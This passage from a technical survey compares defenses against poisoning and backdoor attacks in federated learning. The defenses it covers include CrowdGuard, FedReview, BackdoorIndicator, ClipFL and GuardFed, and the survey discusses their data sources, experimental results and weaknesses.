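FLShield saves users from uploading data but makes them download extra models. Suppose 100 clients train a 10-megabyte model in one round, and ten validators check each representative model. Ordinary training moves about 2 gigabytes, since each client downloads one model and uploads one update. Validation adds 1,000 model downloads, or 10 gigabytes, if the server makes one representative model per client, and 100 downloads, or 1 gigabyte, if it makes one for each of ten clusters. These figures leave out the copies of the previous global model that validators also need. On phones, the extra step also prolongs each round, and some validators will disconnect before they finish.

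Validators also get some information about other clients' training. Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from individual updates and from representative models, each of which represents a cluster. They scored each reconstruction by its perceptual distance from the original, so a higher score means better privacy. Reconstructions from individual updates scored 0.48 on average, and the closest scored 0.13. Those from representative models scored 0.61 on average, with the closest at 0.53, and were unrecognisable.

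A cluster protects its members only if it has several. The algorithm limits the number of clusters but not their size, so a client with very unusual data could end up alone in a cluster. The representative model would then contain only that client's update.

The server must also process individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. Kabir and colleagues propose splitting each update between two servers that compute the representative models together without either seeing the whole update. The operator would then need a second organisation to run the other server, and users would have to trust that organisation not to share its half of each update with the operator.

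### CrowdGuard and FedReview

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) has clients check every individual model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read. The server also works in an enclave, so its operator never sees the individual updates.

Inside the enclave, each client runs its own examples through the other clients' models and records the output of every layer. A backdoor can leave a model's final answers on ordinary images unchanged, but it still shifts the outputs of some inner layers. The client uses statistical tests to find groups of models that deviate from the rest, and votes against them. An enclave cannot guarantee honest votes, because its owner can feed it false data. The server therefore sorts the lists of votes into two clusters, discards the smaller cluster and adopts the most common list in the larger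 one. With a simple majority vote, a mistake by one honest client could let a poisoned model through if 49% of voters were attackers.

In the main test, nine of 20 clients were malicious. Their backdoor worked 80% of the time without a defense and never with CrowdGuard, and the model's ordinary accuracy stayed at 62%. Rieger and colleagues report perfect detection in nearly all their tests, including one in which every client held a different class. The exception was the first round of training from scratch. They write that the attack had no effect in that round and that CrowdGuard accepted every model, though their table shows it rejecting them all.

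The method suits hospitals better than phones, and Rieger and colleagues mainly intend it for cross-silo use. Checking 20 models in an enclave took 29.5 seconds on a powerful server. At that speed, 1,000 models would take about 25 minutes, and each client would have to download all of them. Rieger and colleagues suggest using only some of the clients as validators, but this requires a stronger assumption about how few clients are malicious. The scheme's privacy also depends on the enclaves, and researchers have extracted data from such hardware.

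*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) is simpler. The server sends the updates to reviewers, which are randomly chosen clients that did not train in the current round. Each reviewer uses its own data to measure the loss with each update, ranks the updates and counts how many have an unusually high loss. The server uses the median count as the number of updates to remove and chooses which ones by a vote based on the rankings.

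Zheng and colleagues tested FedReview with 20% of clients malicious. The attackers sent the average update reversed and multiplied by five. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 88% accuracy without an attack and 10% under attack, while FedReview reached 85% under attack. On a handwriting task with 3,597 clients, the figures were 62%, 3% and 57%. These attacks aimed to ruin the whole model, but FedReview can miss damage to a single class because it ranks updates by their average loss.

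The vote works only while most reviewers are honest. With ten reviewers and 20% malicious clients, Zheng and colleagues put the chance that honest reviewers at least equal malicious ones above 99%. The chance of a strict honest majority is about 97%, so attackers would match or outnumber honest reviewers in about three of every 100 rounds. Reviewers also receive individual updates without an enclave or blending to protect them. Kabir and colleagues designed FLShield to avoid this exposure.

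Testing only the combined global model avoids the extra exposure and most of the extra downloads, and it works with secure aggregation. Google already evaluates its keyboard models on users' phones. Testing only the combined model is a weaker defense, however. When Rieger and colleagues tested BaFFLe, an earlier method in which clients vote on the combined model, an attacker who disguised the poisoned updates still planted a backdoor that worked 80% of the time.

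## Public data from another source: server learning and backdoor probes

The operator can download a published dataset once and run every test on its own server, without taking data from users or running anything on their phones. However, someone else collected the dataset for another purpose, so it may differ from the clients' data in style, classes and what the labels mean. Some defenses try to get useful guidance from such data despite these differences. Others look only for backdoors, using images that need not resemble the clients' data.

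### A server that trains on poor data

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* deliberately gives the server poor data. In one task, the clients hold CIFAR-10 photos and the server holds 900 photos from STL-10, another public collection, with 100 for each of the nine classes the two share. STL-10 has no frogs, so the server has no examples of that CIFAR-10 class. In the other task, the clients hold handwritten characters from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to letters, and the server holds 900 characters in a cursive computer font, 20 for each of 45 classes. Many EMNIST classes combine a capital letter with its lower-case form, but the server has only one of the two. Models trained on the server's data alone reached at most about 22% accuracy on either task.

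The defense, RoFSL, uses this data both to filter updates and to train the global model. In each round, the server works out the direction d in which a small change to the model would lower the loss on its own data fastest. An angle filter drops every update that points more than 90 degrees away from d. The alternative, a loss filter, estimates how much an update Δ would improve the server's loss:

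score = Δ · d − ρ‖Δ‖²

The second term penalises large updates, with ρ set to 0.1 in the main experiments. The filter drops the half of the updates with the lowest scores.

Suppose d is (3, 4). An honest update of (4, 3) scores 24 − 2.5 = 21.5. An attacker's update of (50, 0) is only 53 degrees from d, so it passes the angle filter, but it scores 150 − 250 = −100.

The server then combines the remaining updates by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and limits the length of the result. Finally, it trains the new model on its own 900 examples, a step called server learning. A weight γ sets the strength of this step, and when γ = 0, the server still filters updates but skips server learning.

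### Filtering and server learning together

The researchers simulated 450 clients for EMNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with 20 taking part in each round. Half of the attackers reversed their updates and rescaled them by a random factor, and the other half trained on wrong labels. The table shows the final model's accuracy when the clients' class mixes differed strongly.

| Task | Filter | Weight γ | No attackers (%) | 30% attackers (%) | 60% attackers (%) |
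|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | None | 0 | 84.96 | 81.47 | 4.78 |
| EMNIST | None | 0.1 | 84.91 | 81.74 | 7.80 |
| EMNIST | Angle | 0 | 83.46 | 69.12 | 14.31 |
| EMNIST | Angle | 0.1 | 84.10 | 82.57 | 37.67 |
| EMNIST | Loss | 0 | 84.11 | 67.07 | 2.22 |
| EMNIST | Loss | 0.1 | 83.45 | 83.34 | 77.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 71.40 | 61.36 | 11.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.1 | 71.06 | 61.53 | 12.61 |
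| CIFAR-10 | Angle | 0 | 61.87 | 43.63 | 11.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Angle | 0.1 | 68.70 | 61.81 | 16.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | Loss | 0 | 67.38 | 52.03 | 11.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Loss | 0.1 | 67.77 | 64.72 | 44.60 |

When 30% of clients were attackers, filtering alone lowered accuracy. The geometric median can already tolerate a minority of attackers, and the filters probably removed honest updates along with malicious ones. Server learning alone made little difference. When 60% were attackers, neither method worked alone, but combining the loss filter with server learning raised EMNIST accuracy from 2%, the rate expected from guessing, to 77%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered only partly.

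The researchers attribute this result to the server acting as an honest participant that trains in every round and can correct the model when the clients' combined update makes no progress. Training on the server's data alone gives only 22% accuracy, so most of what the EMNIST model learned must have come from honest clients, with the server's data mainly helping their updates reach the model.

The next table shows how the result depends on the weight, using the loss filter and 60% attackers.

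| Weight γ | EMNIST, strong differences (%) | EMNIST, milder differences (%) | CIFAR-10, strong differences (%) | CIFAR-10, milder differences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 11.81 | 9.87 |
| 0.05 | 74.41 | 20.73 | 35.95 | 53.58 |
| 0.1 | 77.32 | 74.66 | 44.60 | 52.89 |
| 0.2 | 76.93 | 79.86 | 38.54 | 42.74 |
| 1.0 | 75.91 | 79.59 | 35.11 | 39.27 |
| 2.0 | 75.96 | 78.79 | 32.96 | 39.82 |

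The angle filter is more sensitive to the weight. On EMNIST with milder differences and no attackers, accuracy fell from 84% without server learning to 61% at γ = 1. The model had come to fit the server's cursive letters well, and the filter then rejected the clients' updates, so learning stopped. The loss filter avoids this because it always keeps half of the updates. So when the server's data doesn't match the clients', a filter that ranks updates seems safer than one that can reject them all.

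The attackers did not know about the server's data or adapt to it. The results also include only overall accuracy, not the final model's accuracy on frogs. A client with mostly frog photos might often lose its place to clients whose photos resemble the server's. An attacker who damages only the frog class would be hard to catch, because the server has no frog photos to test with.

### Probes that need not resemble the clients' data

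A server that only needs to detect backdoors can use out-of-distribution data, meaning images from outside the clients' distribution. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) starts from the observation that when a model receives two backdoors in succession with the same target class, training the second helps to preserve the first. Li and Dai explain that any backdoor, whatever its trigger, trains the model to assign inputs to the target class even though they are unlike that class's normal examples.

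The server uses this effect by planting a harmless backdoor of its own. Before each round, it gives 800 unrelated images random labels from the clients' task and briefly trains the global model on these probes. Honest training should make the model forget the random labels, but a malicious client's backdoor should preserve the ones that match its target class. The server tests each returned model on the probes, one class at a time. On CIFAR-10, it rejects the model if accuracy on any class exceeds 95%. For example, if a model still labels 78 of 80 "bird" probes as birds, the server rejects it and concludes that the attacker's target is "bird".

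Li and Dai simulated 100 clients with CIFAR-10 data and selected ten in each round. In one test, an attacker began planting a pixel-pattern backdoor in round 1,200. The server caught 99.2% of the malicious updates and wrongly rejected 15.0% of the honest ones. The backdoor worked 15.5% of the time, compared with 78.3% without a defense. Detection was often worse when the attack began earlier. It was worst against a more sophisticated attack that began in round 400, when the server caught only 16.8% of the malicious updates, although that backdoor rarely worked even without a defense.

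The source of the probes mattered more for false alarms than for detection:

| Source of the 800 probes | Malicious updates caught (%) | Honest updates wrongly rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photos of other classes | 95.6 | 22.4 |
| Assorted images from a large collection | 95.8 | 19.0 |
| EMNIST characters | 93.0 | 32.3 |
| Random noise | 90.0 | 41.3 |

Even random-noise probes caught most attacks, but with photos as probes the server wrongly rejected far fewer honest updates. About 200 photos were enough. The server wrongly rejected 53% of honest updates with 100 photos and 23.5% with 200, about the same as with 800.

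### Why honest clients fail the test

*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) traces the false alarms to neural networks' tendency to assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence. If an honest client's model labels nearly every unfamiliar image "ship", it gets nearly all the "ship" probes right and looks malicious. Some honest models came close to the 95% threshold or passed it even when the server had planted nothing. Random labels made the problem worse, because the server could teach the model different labels for similar images.

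Their defense, Coward, reverses the test by having the server plant its own backdoor and check whether it survives. The server adds a trigger to some unrelated images and trains the global model to assign them all to one class. A later backdoor with a different target class tends to overwrite this one, while honest training mostly leaves it in place, so the server rejects a model if the planted backdoor works less than 5% of the time. In tests with one attacker on three datasets, Coward caught more than 95% of malicious updates and rejected fewer than 10.5% of honest ones. By the same logic, an attacker who chose the server's target class might escape detection.

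Coward also handles mismatched label sets. Label 0, for example, means the digit zero in EMNIST but "airplane" in CIFAR-10. The server assigns each class of unrelated images a fixed label from the clients' task, so it might label every handwritten zero "airplane". The pairing is arbitrary, but keeping it constant makes the model's outputs more stable.

### Occupying the space a backdoor would use

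A detector that misses some updates in every round can let a backdoor build up. In *TrojanDam*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested BackdoorIndicator against an attacker who took part from the start of training. The backdoor worked 40% of the time before detection became reliable.

TrojanDam defends against backdoors without trying to identify malicious clients. It relies on the fact that honest training barely changes many of a model's parameters, so honest updates do little to cancel a backdoor stored there when the server averages all the updates. In one experiment, attackers avoided the 10% of parameters that honest training changed most. After 80 rounds, their backdoor worked 66.4% of the time, more than twice as often as an ordinary one.

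The server tries to keep these neglected parameters in use by training them on two sets of unrelated images before each round. It adds fresh noise and random labels to the first set. It labels the second set, which substitutes for the clients' data, with the global model's predictions. The server compares how the two sets affect the model to find the parts that matter most to a backdoor and least to the main task, and trains only those. A malicious update then has to compete with honest updates in which these parameters are already active.

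This design does not require judging any client, so it is easier to combine with secure aggregation. The published version still handles individual updates, because it limits each one to the average length. BackdoorIndicator and Coward must test every client's model separately. All three methods address only backdoors, so an operator would need another defense against attackers who want to ruin the model's overall performance.

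### Backdoors made of unrelated images

Attackers can also use out-of-distribution images, as Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) show in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*. Their trigger is a whole unrelated image. For example, an attacker could train a traffic-sign model to classify any roadside tree as a particular sign, without putting a sticker on anything. In the main tests, the clients held CIFAR photos, and the attackers added images of handwritten digits to their training data. The attackers also kept their models close to honestly trained ones. With 20% malicious clients, the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time against most of the existing defenses tested.

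A trusted dataset of ordinary photos would probably not reveal this backdoor, since it contains no digits. The tests did not include BackdoorIndicator or TrojanDam. The attack fits the assumption behind both defenses that backdoor inputs lie outside the normal distribution, but this does not show that they would stop it, particularly as the attackers can choose images similar to the server's probes.

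Xu and colleagues also propose a defense that needs no server data. Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of the values passing through them. Training on digits shifts these statistics, most clearly in the first of these layers. The server sorts the clients' models into two groups by these statistics and keeps the larger group. With non-IID clients, the defense cut the attack's average success rate to 7.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.04% on CIFAR-100. It works only if the models have these layers and most of the participating clients are honest.

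### Proxy data cut from the clients' own benchmark

Many papers use "proxy data" or "reference data" to mean a slice of the same benchmark that supplies the clients' data. A clear example is MASA, a defense that Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) proposed in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*. The server trains each client's model to increase its loss on clean examples. The parameters that store a backdoor are largely inactive on these examples, and the researchers found that backdoored models get worse at their normal task faster. The server adds up each model's loss during this training and rejects models whose total is unusually far above the median.

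The proxy dataset was 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images. The researchers also tried smaller sets. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked.

| Images in the proxy set | Clients with similar data (%) | Clients with non-IID data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| 200 | 0.58 | 1.72 |
| 125 | 0.84 | 6.78 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 60.37 |
| 50 | 1.19 | 99.99 |

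When clients had similar data, 50 images were enough for the defense to work. With non-IID clients, the defense weakened at 125 images and collapsed below that. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between about 86% and 91% throughout, so an operator who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the defense failing.

These figures show how many examples MASA needs when the examples match the clients' data. A slice of CIFAR-10 has the clients' classes, image size and labelling rules, so shrinking it only makes the sample less reliable. A dataset from another source also differs systematically from the clients' data, and collecting more of it does not remove those differences. Suppose 20% of users' photos show night scenes. A random sample of 50 would include about ten of them, but a public collection without night scenes would include none even if it held 50,000 photos.

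A real server also could not obtain the slice without collecting user data. In MASA's main simulation, 1% of the training set equals about 25 images from each of 20 clients. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy data must overlap with the main task, which may conflict with privacy in sensitive settings. They also tested 500 artificial images of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the backdoor worked at most 1.5% of the time. Using artificial images avoids copying clients' images, but it still requires a generator that can already produce the right kind of data.

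*Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes similar assumptions for its defense, REFD, which requires a small reference dataset of real, correctly labelled examples with equal numbers from each class. The server runs every client's model on this set and checks how evenly the model's predictions are spread across the classes and how confident they are. A model that labels 400 images in a balanced set of 1,000 as "truck" gets a low score, as does one with low confidence on every image. The server rejects the models with the lowest combined scores. Neither measure compares predictions with the correct labels, so the labels are used only to balance the set.

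The REFD experiments used the benchmark's full test set of 10,000 images as the reference dataset. Reducing it to 1,000 made no significant difference. When clients' data differed most, REFD kept accuracy on clothing photos above 70% under the researchers' own attacks, compared with around 40% for the best existing defense. Like the MASA tests, these experiments show that a small, well-matched set is enough, but they don't test a poorly matched one. Cao and colleagues' main tests of FLTrust don't either.

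The methods also differ in how much work the server does. MASA makes five passes over 500 images for each client, so 1,000 updates would take 2.5 million single-image training computations per round. REFD with 1,000 images would need one million predictions, which each require less computation because they do not change the model.

### Missing counterparts, labels and licences

Some tasks have no matching public data. Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker may have no real data, and give the example of a study of people with a rare disease, who might join anonymously because they fear higher insurance premiums or being turned down for a job. The server would lack real data too, and REFD needs a balanced set of real examples. Probes are more practical here because they can come from anywhere, though they detect only backdoors. Keyboards are an intermediate case, since public text is plentiful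 but differs from private messages.

Even where similar data exists, its labels may not fit the task. STL-10 includes monkeys but no frogs, so an operator whose task includes frogs would have to find photos elsewhere or leave that class untested. Datasets can also define the same class differently, as with EMNIST's mixed capital and lower-case letters. An update from an honest client that labels by the task's rules may then raise the loss on the server's data. The operator can have staff relabel a few hundred images, unless the labels depend on users' own behaviour.

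Public datasets are not always licensed for commercial use. The STL-10 photos come from ImageNet, whose terms of access allow only non-commercial research and education, and ImageNet does not own the copyright in the photos. Server learning and the probe methods train the global model on the server's images, while REFD only tests models on them. A licence that permits testing but not training would therefore rule out most of these defenses. A company could choose a dataset with a commercial licence or take its own photos, but it would still need to check that nobody had tampered with any data it downloaded.

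## Data from ready-made generators: ClipFL and GuardFed

If an operator can't find public photos of frogs, a generative model can make some. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, generate pictures from written descriptions. The operator supplies the task's class names and gets as many labelled pictures as it wants, without asking users for anything. A language model can similarly write validation text for a keyboard app.

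### From class names to labelled pictures

Stable Diffusion was trained to remove noise from captioned images. To make a new image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. If the prompt is "a photo of a frog", the server labels the result "frog". *Federated Generative Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) notes that different starting noise gives different images from the same prompt, so one prompt per class can produce a whole dataset.

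The operator chooses the number of denoising steps and the guidance scale. At each step, the model estimates the noise once with the prompt (e₁) and once without it (e₀), then uses e₀ + s(e₁ − e₀), where s is the guidance scale. At s = 7, the prompt has seven times its normal effect. Stronger guidance makes the pictures match the prompt more reliably but also makes them more alike.

### ClipFL: ranking clients on generated pictures

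Morafah, Chang and colleagues (2024) used such pictures as validation data in *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels*. Their method, ClipFL, looks for clients with many wrongly labeled examples. They simulated 100 clients and, for half of them, replaced 50% or 80% of each client's labels with random wrong ones.

In each of the first 80 rounds, the server selects ten clients, measures the accuracy of their models on the validation data and averages only the five most accurate. Each of the other five clients gets a point. After round 80, the server permanently excludes the 50 clients with the most points and trains for another 40 rounds with the rest. The server selects each client about eight times before excluding any, which protects honest clients with unusual data, who may do badly once by chance.

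Morafah and colleagues first used 5,000 real images from the clients' benchmark for validation. They then replaced these with 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion v1-4, with equal numbers from each class, generated using 40 steps and a guidance scale of 7. The table shows the final model's accuracy.

| Task | Clients' data | Wrong labels at noisy clients | Plain averaging (%) | ClipFL, real images (%) | ClipFL, generated images (%) |
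|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 50% | 55.64 | 69.42 | 69.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 80% | 42.18 | 59.14 | 58.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | IID | 50% | 42.06 | 43.20 | 42.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | IID | 80% | 31.71 | 41.21 | 40.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-IID | 50% | 43.37 | 49.56 | 49.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-IID | 80% | 34.59 | 48.34 | 47.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-IID | 50% | 40.16 | 42.74 | 42.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-IID | 80% | 31.35 | 37.02 | 36.37 |

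Accuracy was slightly lower with generated images than with real ones in all eight settings, even though there were twice as many generated images. The gap was at most 0.58 percentage points with IID clients and 0.65 with non-IID clients.

The loss is probably small because ClipFL only ranks clients. If every model scores ten points lower on generated pictures than on photos, the ranking stays the same. The differences between clients were also large, since the noisy clients had trained on labels that were half or mostly wrong. The classes were common animals, vehicles and household objects, which appear often in the web pictures used to train a generator.

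### Noisy clients and attackers

The noisy clients in these experiments were careless rather than malicious. They made random errors that damaged every class, and they did not try to hide these errors. An attacker could behave well for the first 80 rounds and attack in the last 40, when ClipFL no longer tests clients. A backdoor could pass the accuracy test in any round. The attacker can also download the same generator, make similar pictures from the same class names, and check an update against them before sending it.

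ClipFL is imprecise even when clients' wrong labels are honest mistakes. When noisy clients had fewer than 30% wrong labels, plain averaging did better, so excluding clients did more harm than their wrong labels did. With real validation images, non-IID clients and 50% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, only 72% of the excluded clients were noisy, so the server excluded 14 clean clients and kept 14 noisy ones. Morafah and colleagues report only the final accuracy for generated validation images.

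The points system also needs clients that take part repeatedly. A phone that takes part once can collect at most one point, so ClipFL suits a group of organisations better than a phone keyboard app.

Few tests have used generated images against real attackers. One is the MASA test with artificial images. Another is in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In its defense, CLIP-Fed, the server generates images from varied prompts, such as "a frog partially obscured by leaves", then adds noise to the image frequencies that visible triggers disturb most, to imitate unseen triggers.

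CLIP-Fed uses these images to repair the global model rather than to score clients. The server first groups similar client models and averages a group that contains at least half of them. It then retrains the averaged model on the generated images using CLIP, a public model that matches images to descriptions. This moves the model's representation of each class closer to CLIP's, which weakens the link between a trigger and its target class.

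The next table shows how often backdoors worked. FLAME, an earlier defense, also groups client models but has no server data.

| Task | Trigger | Plain averaging (%) | FLTrust (%) | FLAME (%) | CLIP-Fed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One pixel pattern | 96.11 | 84.78 | 3.55 | 2.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pattern split among attackers | 91.69 | 46.69 | 4.22 | 1.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | One pixel pattern | 97.12 | 48.48 | 38.02 | 0.39 |
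| CIFAR-100 | Pattern split among attackers | 93.68 | 56.88 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

FLAME stopped most of these backdoors without any images, so grouping probably accounts for much of CLIP-Fed's protection too. The repair still seems to help. In the two CIFAR-10 tests, CLIP-Fed classified about 82% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 71% to 73% for FLAME. When Gai and colleagues left out either half of the retraining, the single-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10 worked 6% to 7% of the time instead of 2.6%. These comparisons don't separate the value of the generated images from that of CLIP's own knowledge.

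### Training on generated pictures

Training the global model on generated pictures is riskier than ranking clients with them, because the model can learn their flaws. *DART* (Bekdache and Shanbhag, 2025) measured this in a study of image corruption such as blur, noise and frost, with no attackers. The server trains a copy of the global model on unlabelled images. The copy is trained to give the same prediction for an image and two distorted versions of it, while staying close to the original model's predictions.

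Tests of this approach used real photos from a different public dataset and images from BigGAN, an older image generator. The table shows the change in accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| Server's images | Differences between clients | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photos | Slight | −1.1 | +6.9 |
| Real photos | Moderate | −1.2 | +6.2 |
| BigGAN pictures | Slight | −3.4 | +2.9 |
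| BigGAN pictures | Moderate | −3.2 | +4.8 |

The generated pictures brought a smaller gain and about three times the loss. DART uses no labels, so wrong labels can't explain the difference. The cause is more likely something in the pictures, and a newer generator might do better.

### Wrong labels, rare cases and medical scans

The server labels each generated picture with the class it requested, which may not be what the picture shows. One CIFAR-100 class is "ray", meaning the fish, but a generator given only that word might draw sunbeams. If all 100 "ray" pictures showed sunbeams, honest and poisoned models would both fail on them, and the server would miss an attack on that class. Using more specific prompts and checking a few pictures per class would prevent most such errors.

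*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* lists limited quantity, a different distribution, missing data and partly wrong labels as the usual faults of synthetic data. A prompted generator largely solves the quantity problem, since making more pictures takes only computing time. It also lets the operator balance the classes, which avoids the skew that weakened FLTrust in tests by Mouri and colleagues.

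Missing cases are harder to fix. A generator tends to produce typical examples, so the prompt "a photo of a car" may return a thousand clean cars in daylight and none buried in snow. Varied prompts like those in CLIP-Fed help only with the cases the operator thinks of.

Specialist images have both problems. A general-purpose generator asked for a chest scan with an early tumour might draw a convincing scan with no tumour, or with one that no doctor would recognise. The operator's staff could not spot these errors, so a radiologist would have to check every image. Morafah and colleagues point out that bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health maintain public medical datasets, which may be a better source. None of the image tests above used medical scans, so the small loss in ClipFL is weak evidence of how well generated data would work for hospitals.

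### GuardFed: more rows from a small real sample

For data in tables, a server can fit a simple generator to a few real records. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, use a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that models the values in each column separately from the links between columns. It works in five steps:

1. Replace each value with its rank in the column, written as a fraction u between 0 and 1.
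2. Turn each rank into a normal score, z = Φ⁻¹(u), which is the point on the standard bell curve with that fraction of the curve below it.
3. Estimate how strongly the scores in different columns correlate.
4. Draw new scores at random from a joint normal distribution with the same correlations.
5. Turn each new score back into a rank, u = Φ(z), and take the value at that rank in the original column.

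Suppose the columns are age and income, and their scores have a correlation of 0.6. The server draws an age score of 1, which corresponds to a rank of 0.84. The income score is 0.6 times the age score plus 0.8 times a separate random draw. If that draw is −0.75, the income score is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which corresponds to the median income. The new record describes someone who has the median income and is older than 84% of the sample. The method generates the label in the same way, as one more column.

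GuardFed defends against attackers who try to make a model both less accurate and less fair. Some of them flip a sensitive attribute in their training data, such as recording women as men, and others send updates designed to lower accuracy. The server trains a reference model on its data, with weights that remove the link between the sensitive attribute and the label. It then gives each client this trust score:

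trust = max(0, cosine) · e^(−τ · gap)

The cosine compares the client's update with the reference, as in FLTrust. The gap is the difference in the client model's true positive rate between two groups, for example between the share of high-earning women and the share of high-earning men it classifies correctly. The constant τ sets how strongly the gap lowers the score. With τ = 10 and a cosine of 0.8, a gap of 0.02 gives a score of 0.65, while a gap of 0.30 gives 0.04. The server averages only the updates that score above a threshold.

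Li and colleagues tested GuardFed on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and Adult, a dataset for predicting income. The server held 1% of the original training data and generated another 4%. It selected 20 of 100 clients per round, and 20% of them were malicious. The table shows results for non-IID clients when some attackers targeted fairness and the others targeted accuracy.

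| Method | COMPAS accuracy (%) | COMPAS gap | Adult accuracy (%) | Adult gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.58 | 0.034 | 78.34 | 0.025 |
| Median | 65.32 | 0.258 | 82.09 | 0.018 |
| FLTrust | 63.17 | 0.217 | 81.74 | 0.220 |
| GuardFed | 65.83 | 0.055 | 82.58 | 0.015 |

The small gaps for plain averaging mean little, because a model that guesses performs equally badly on both groups. GuardFed did best overall, but on Adult the median came close without any server data. On COMPAS, FLTrust's gap was already 0.200 with no attackers, so GuardFed's advantage there comes mostly from its fairness measures rather than from resisting the attack. GuardFed's accuracy varied by less than 1.5% as the share of attackers rose to 50%, but with τ = 50 the model broke down under attack.

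Generated rows seemed to help. Li and colleagues increased the server's data from 1% of the training set, all of it real, to 10% by adding generated rows. Accuracy and fairness both improved, and under attack the gap on Adult fell from about 0.07 at 4% to 0.01 at 10%. A model trained on very few records tends to memorise them, and the extra rows probably reduce this.

The extra rows add no information about people outside the sample. If the training set has 6,000 records, the server holds 60 real ones and generates 240. A group that makes up 1% of the population is more likely than not to be absent from the 60, in which case the copula cannot generate records for it. The copula also misses patterns that a correlation cannot express. If the youngest and oldest people both have a high risk of some illness, the correlation between age and illness may be close to zero, and the generated records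 will show no link.

GuardFed therefore expands a set of trusted data but still needs an initial sample. In the experiments, the first 1% came from the same dataset as the clients' data. A real operator would have to get it from staff, volunteers or a public source, and the people in the sample would bear the privacy risk. The generated records do not fully protect their privacy, because step 5 reuses real values, so an unusual salary can reappear exactly.

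### The price of a closer match

Prompting a generator with class names reveals nothing about the clients if the generator was trained only on public data. People in that public data still face some risk because diffusion models can memorise training images, as Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2024) note in *Synthetic Data Aided Federated Learning Using Foundation Models*. Making the generated images more like the clients' data usually requires information from clients.

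In *Scaling Synthetic-Image Pre-Training for Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Vision Models* (2026), each device converts its images into numerical features, groups similar ones and uploads each group's average with its class label. The server adds noise to these averages, and a diffusion model turns them into training pictures in a similar style. The paper reports that these pictures differ in detail from the originals, even when the originals contain faces or text. But if a group holds only one photo, its average is that photo's features. The uploaded labels also reveal to the server which classes each device has.

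Abacha and colleagues offer stronger protection by having each client run a ready-made diffusion model itself. The client generates images that resemble its own data, under differential privacy, and uploads some for the server to share. In a test with five clients that each held two CIFAR-10 classes, this raised accuracy from 28.3% to 37.2%. They designed the method for health institutions but tested it only on CIFAR-10.

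Both methods aim to improve training, but a server could use the resulting pictures as validation data. It would then depend on what clients send, and a malicious client could upload false features or mislabelled pictures. GIC, a method from *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), needs nothing from clients. It uses the backdoored model to adapt the server's images to what the model has learned, so it relies on a model that attackers have already changed.

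## Generators trained by the clients: PDGAN and federated conditional GANs

A ready-made generator can produce a typical frog, but it wasn't trained on the users' photos. Those photos are on the clients, whose updates contain traces of them. The server can use these traces to reconstruct similar images, or it can have the clients train a generator together. Either way, the images should match the clients' data better than a ready-made generator's would. However, the trusted data then comes from the same clients that the server wants to check.

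### How a generative adversarial network learns

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. The discriminator, D, takes a picture and outputs the probability that it is real. Jin and Li (2023), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, give the standard objective, in which E means an average over many pictures:

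min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training the discriminator raises the objective, and training the generator lowers it. For example, if the discriminator gives a real picture a 0.9 probability of being real and a generated one 0.2, the objective is ln 0.9 + ln(1 − 0.2), or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can only guess, both probabilities are 0.5 and the objective falls to about −1.39.

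In a conditional GAN, the generator and discriminator also receive a class label. To fool the discriminator, the generator must produce a convincing 7 when the label is "7", so its pictures come with labels. But the discriminator learns by comparing generated pictures with real ones, which a federated server doesn't have.

### PDGAN: testing clients on reconstructed data

*PDGAN*, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues presented at a conference in December 2019, uses a GAN on the server to reconstruct training data from the clients' updates. The server then measures the accuracy of each client's model on the reconstructed pictures and leaves any model that scores below a fixed threshold out of that round.

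PDGAN resisted the poisoning attacks in its experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks* (2022), from the same group, reported similar success on both datasets. Both contain small greyscale images in ten classes of similar size, and such images are among the easiest for a GAN to imitate. The results are therefore weak evidence that the approach would work on colour photos or with clients whose data differ greatly.

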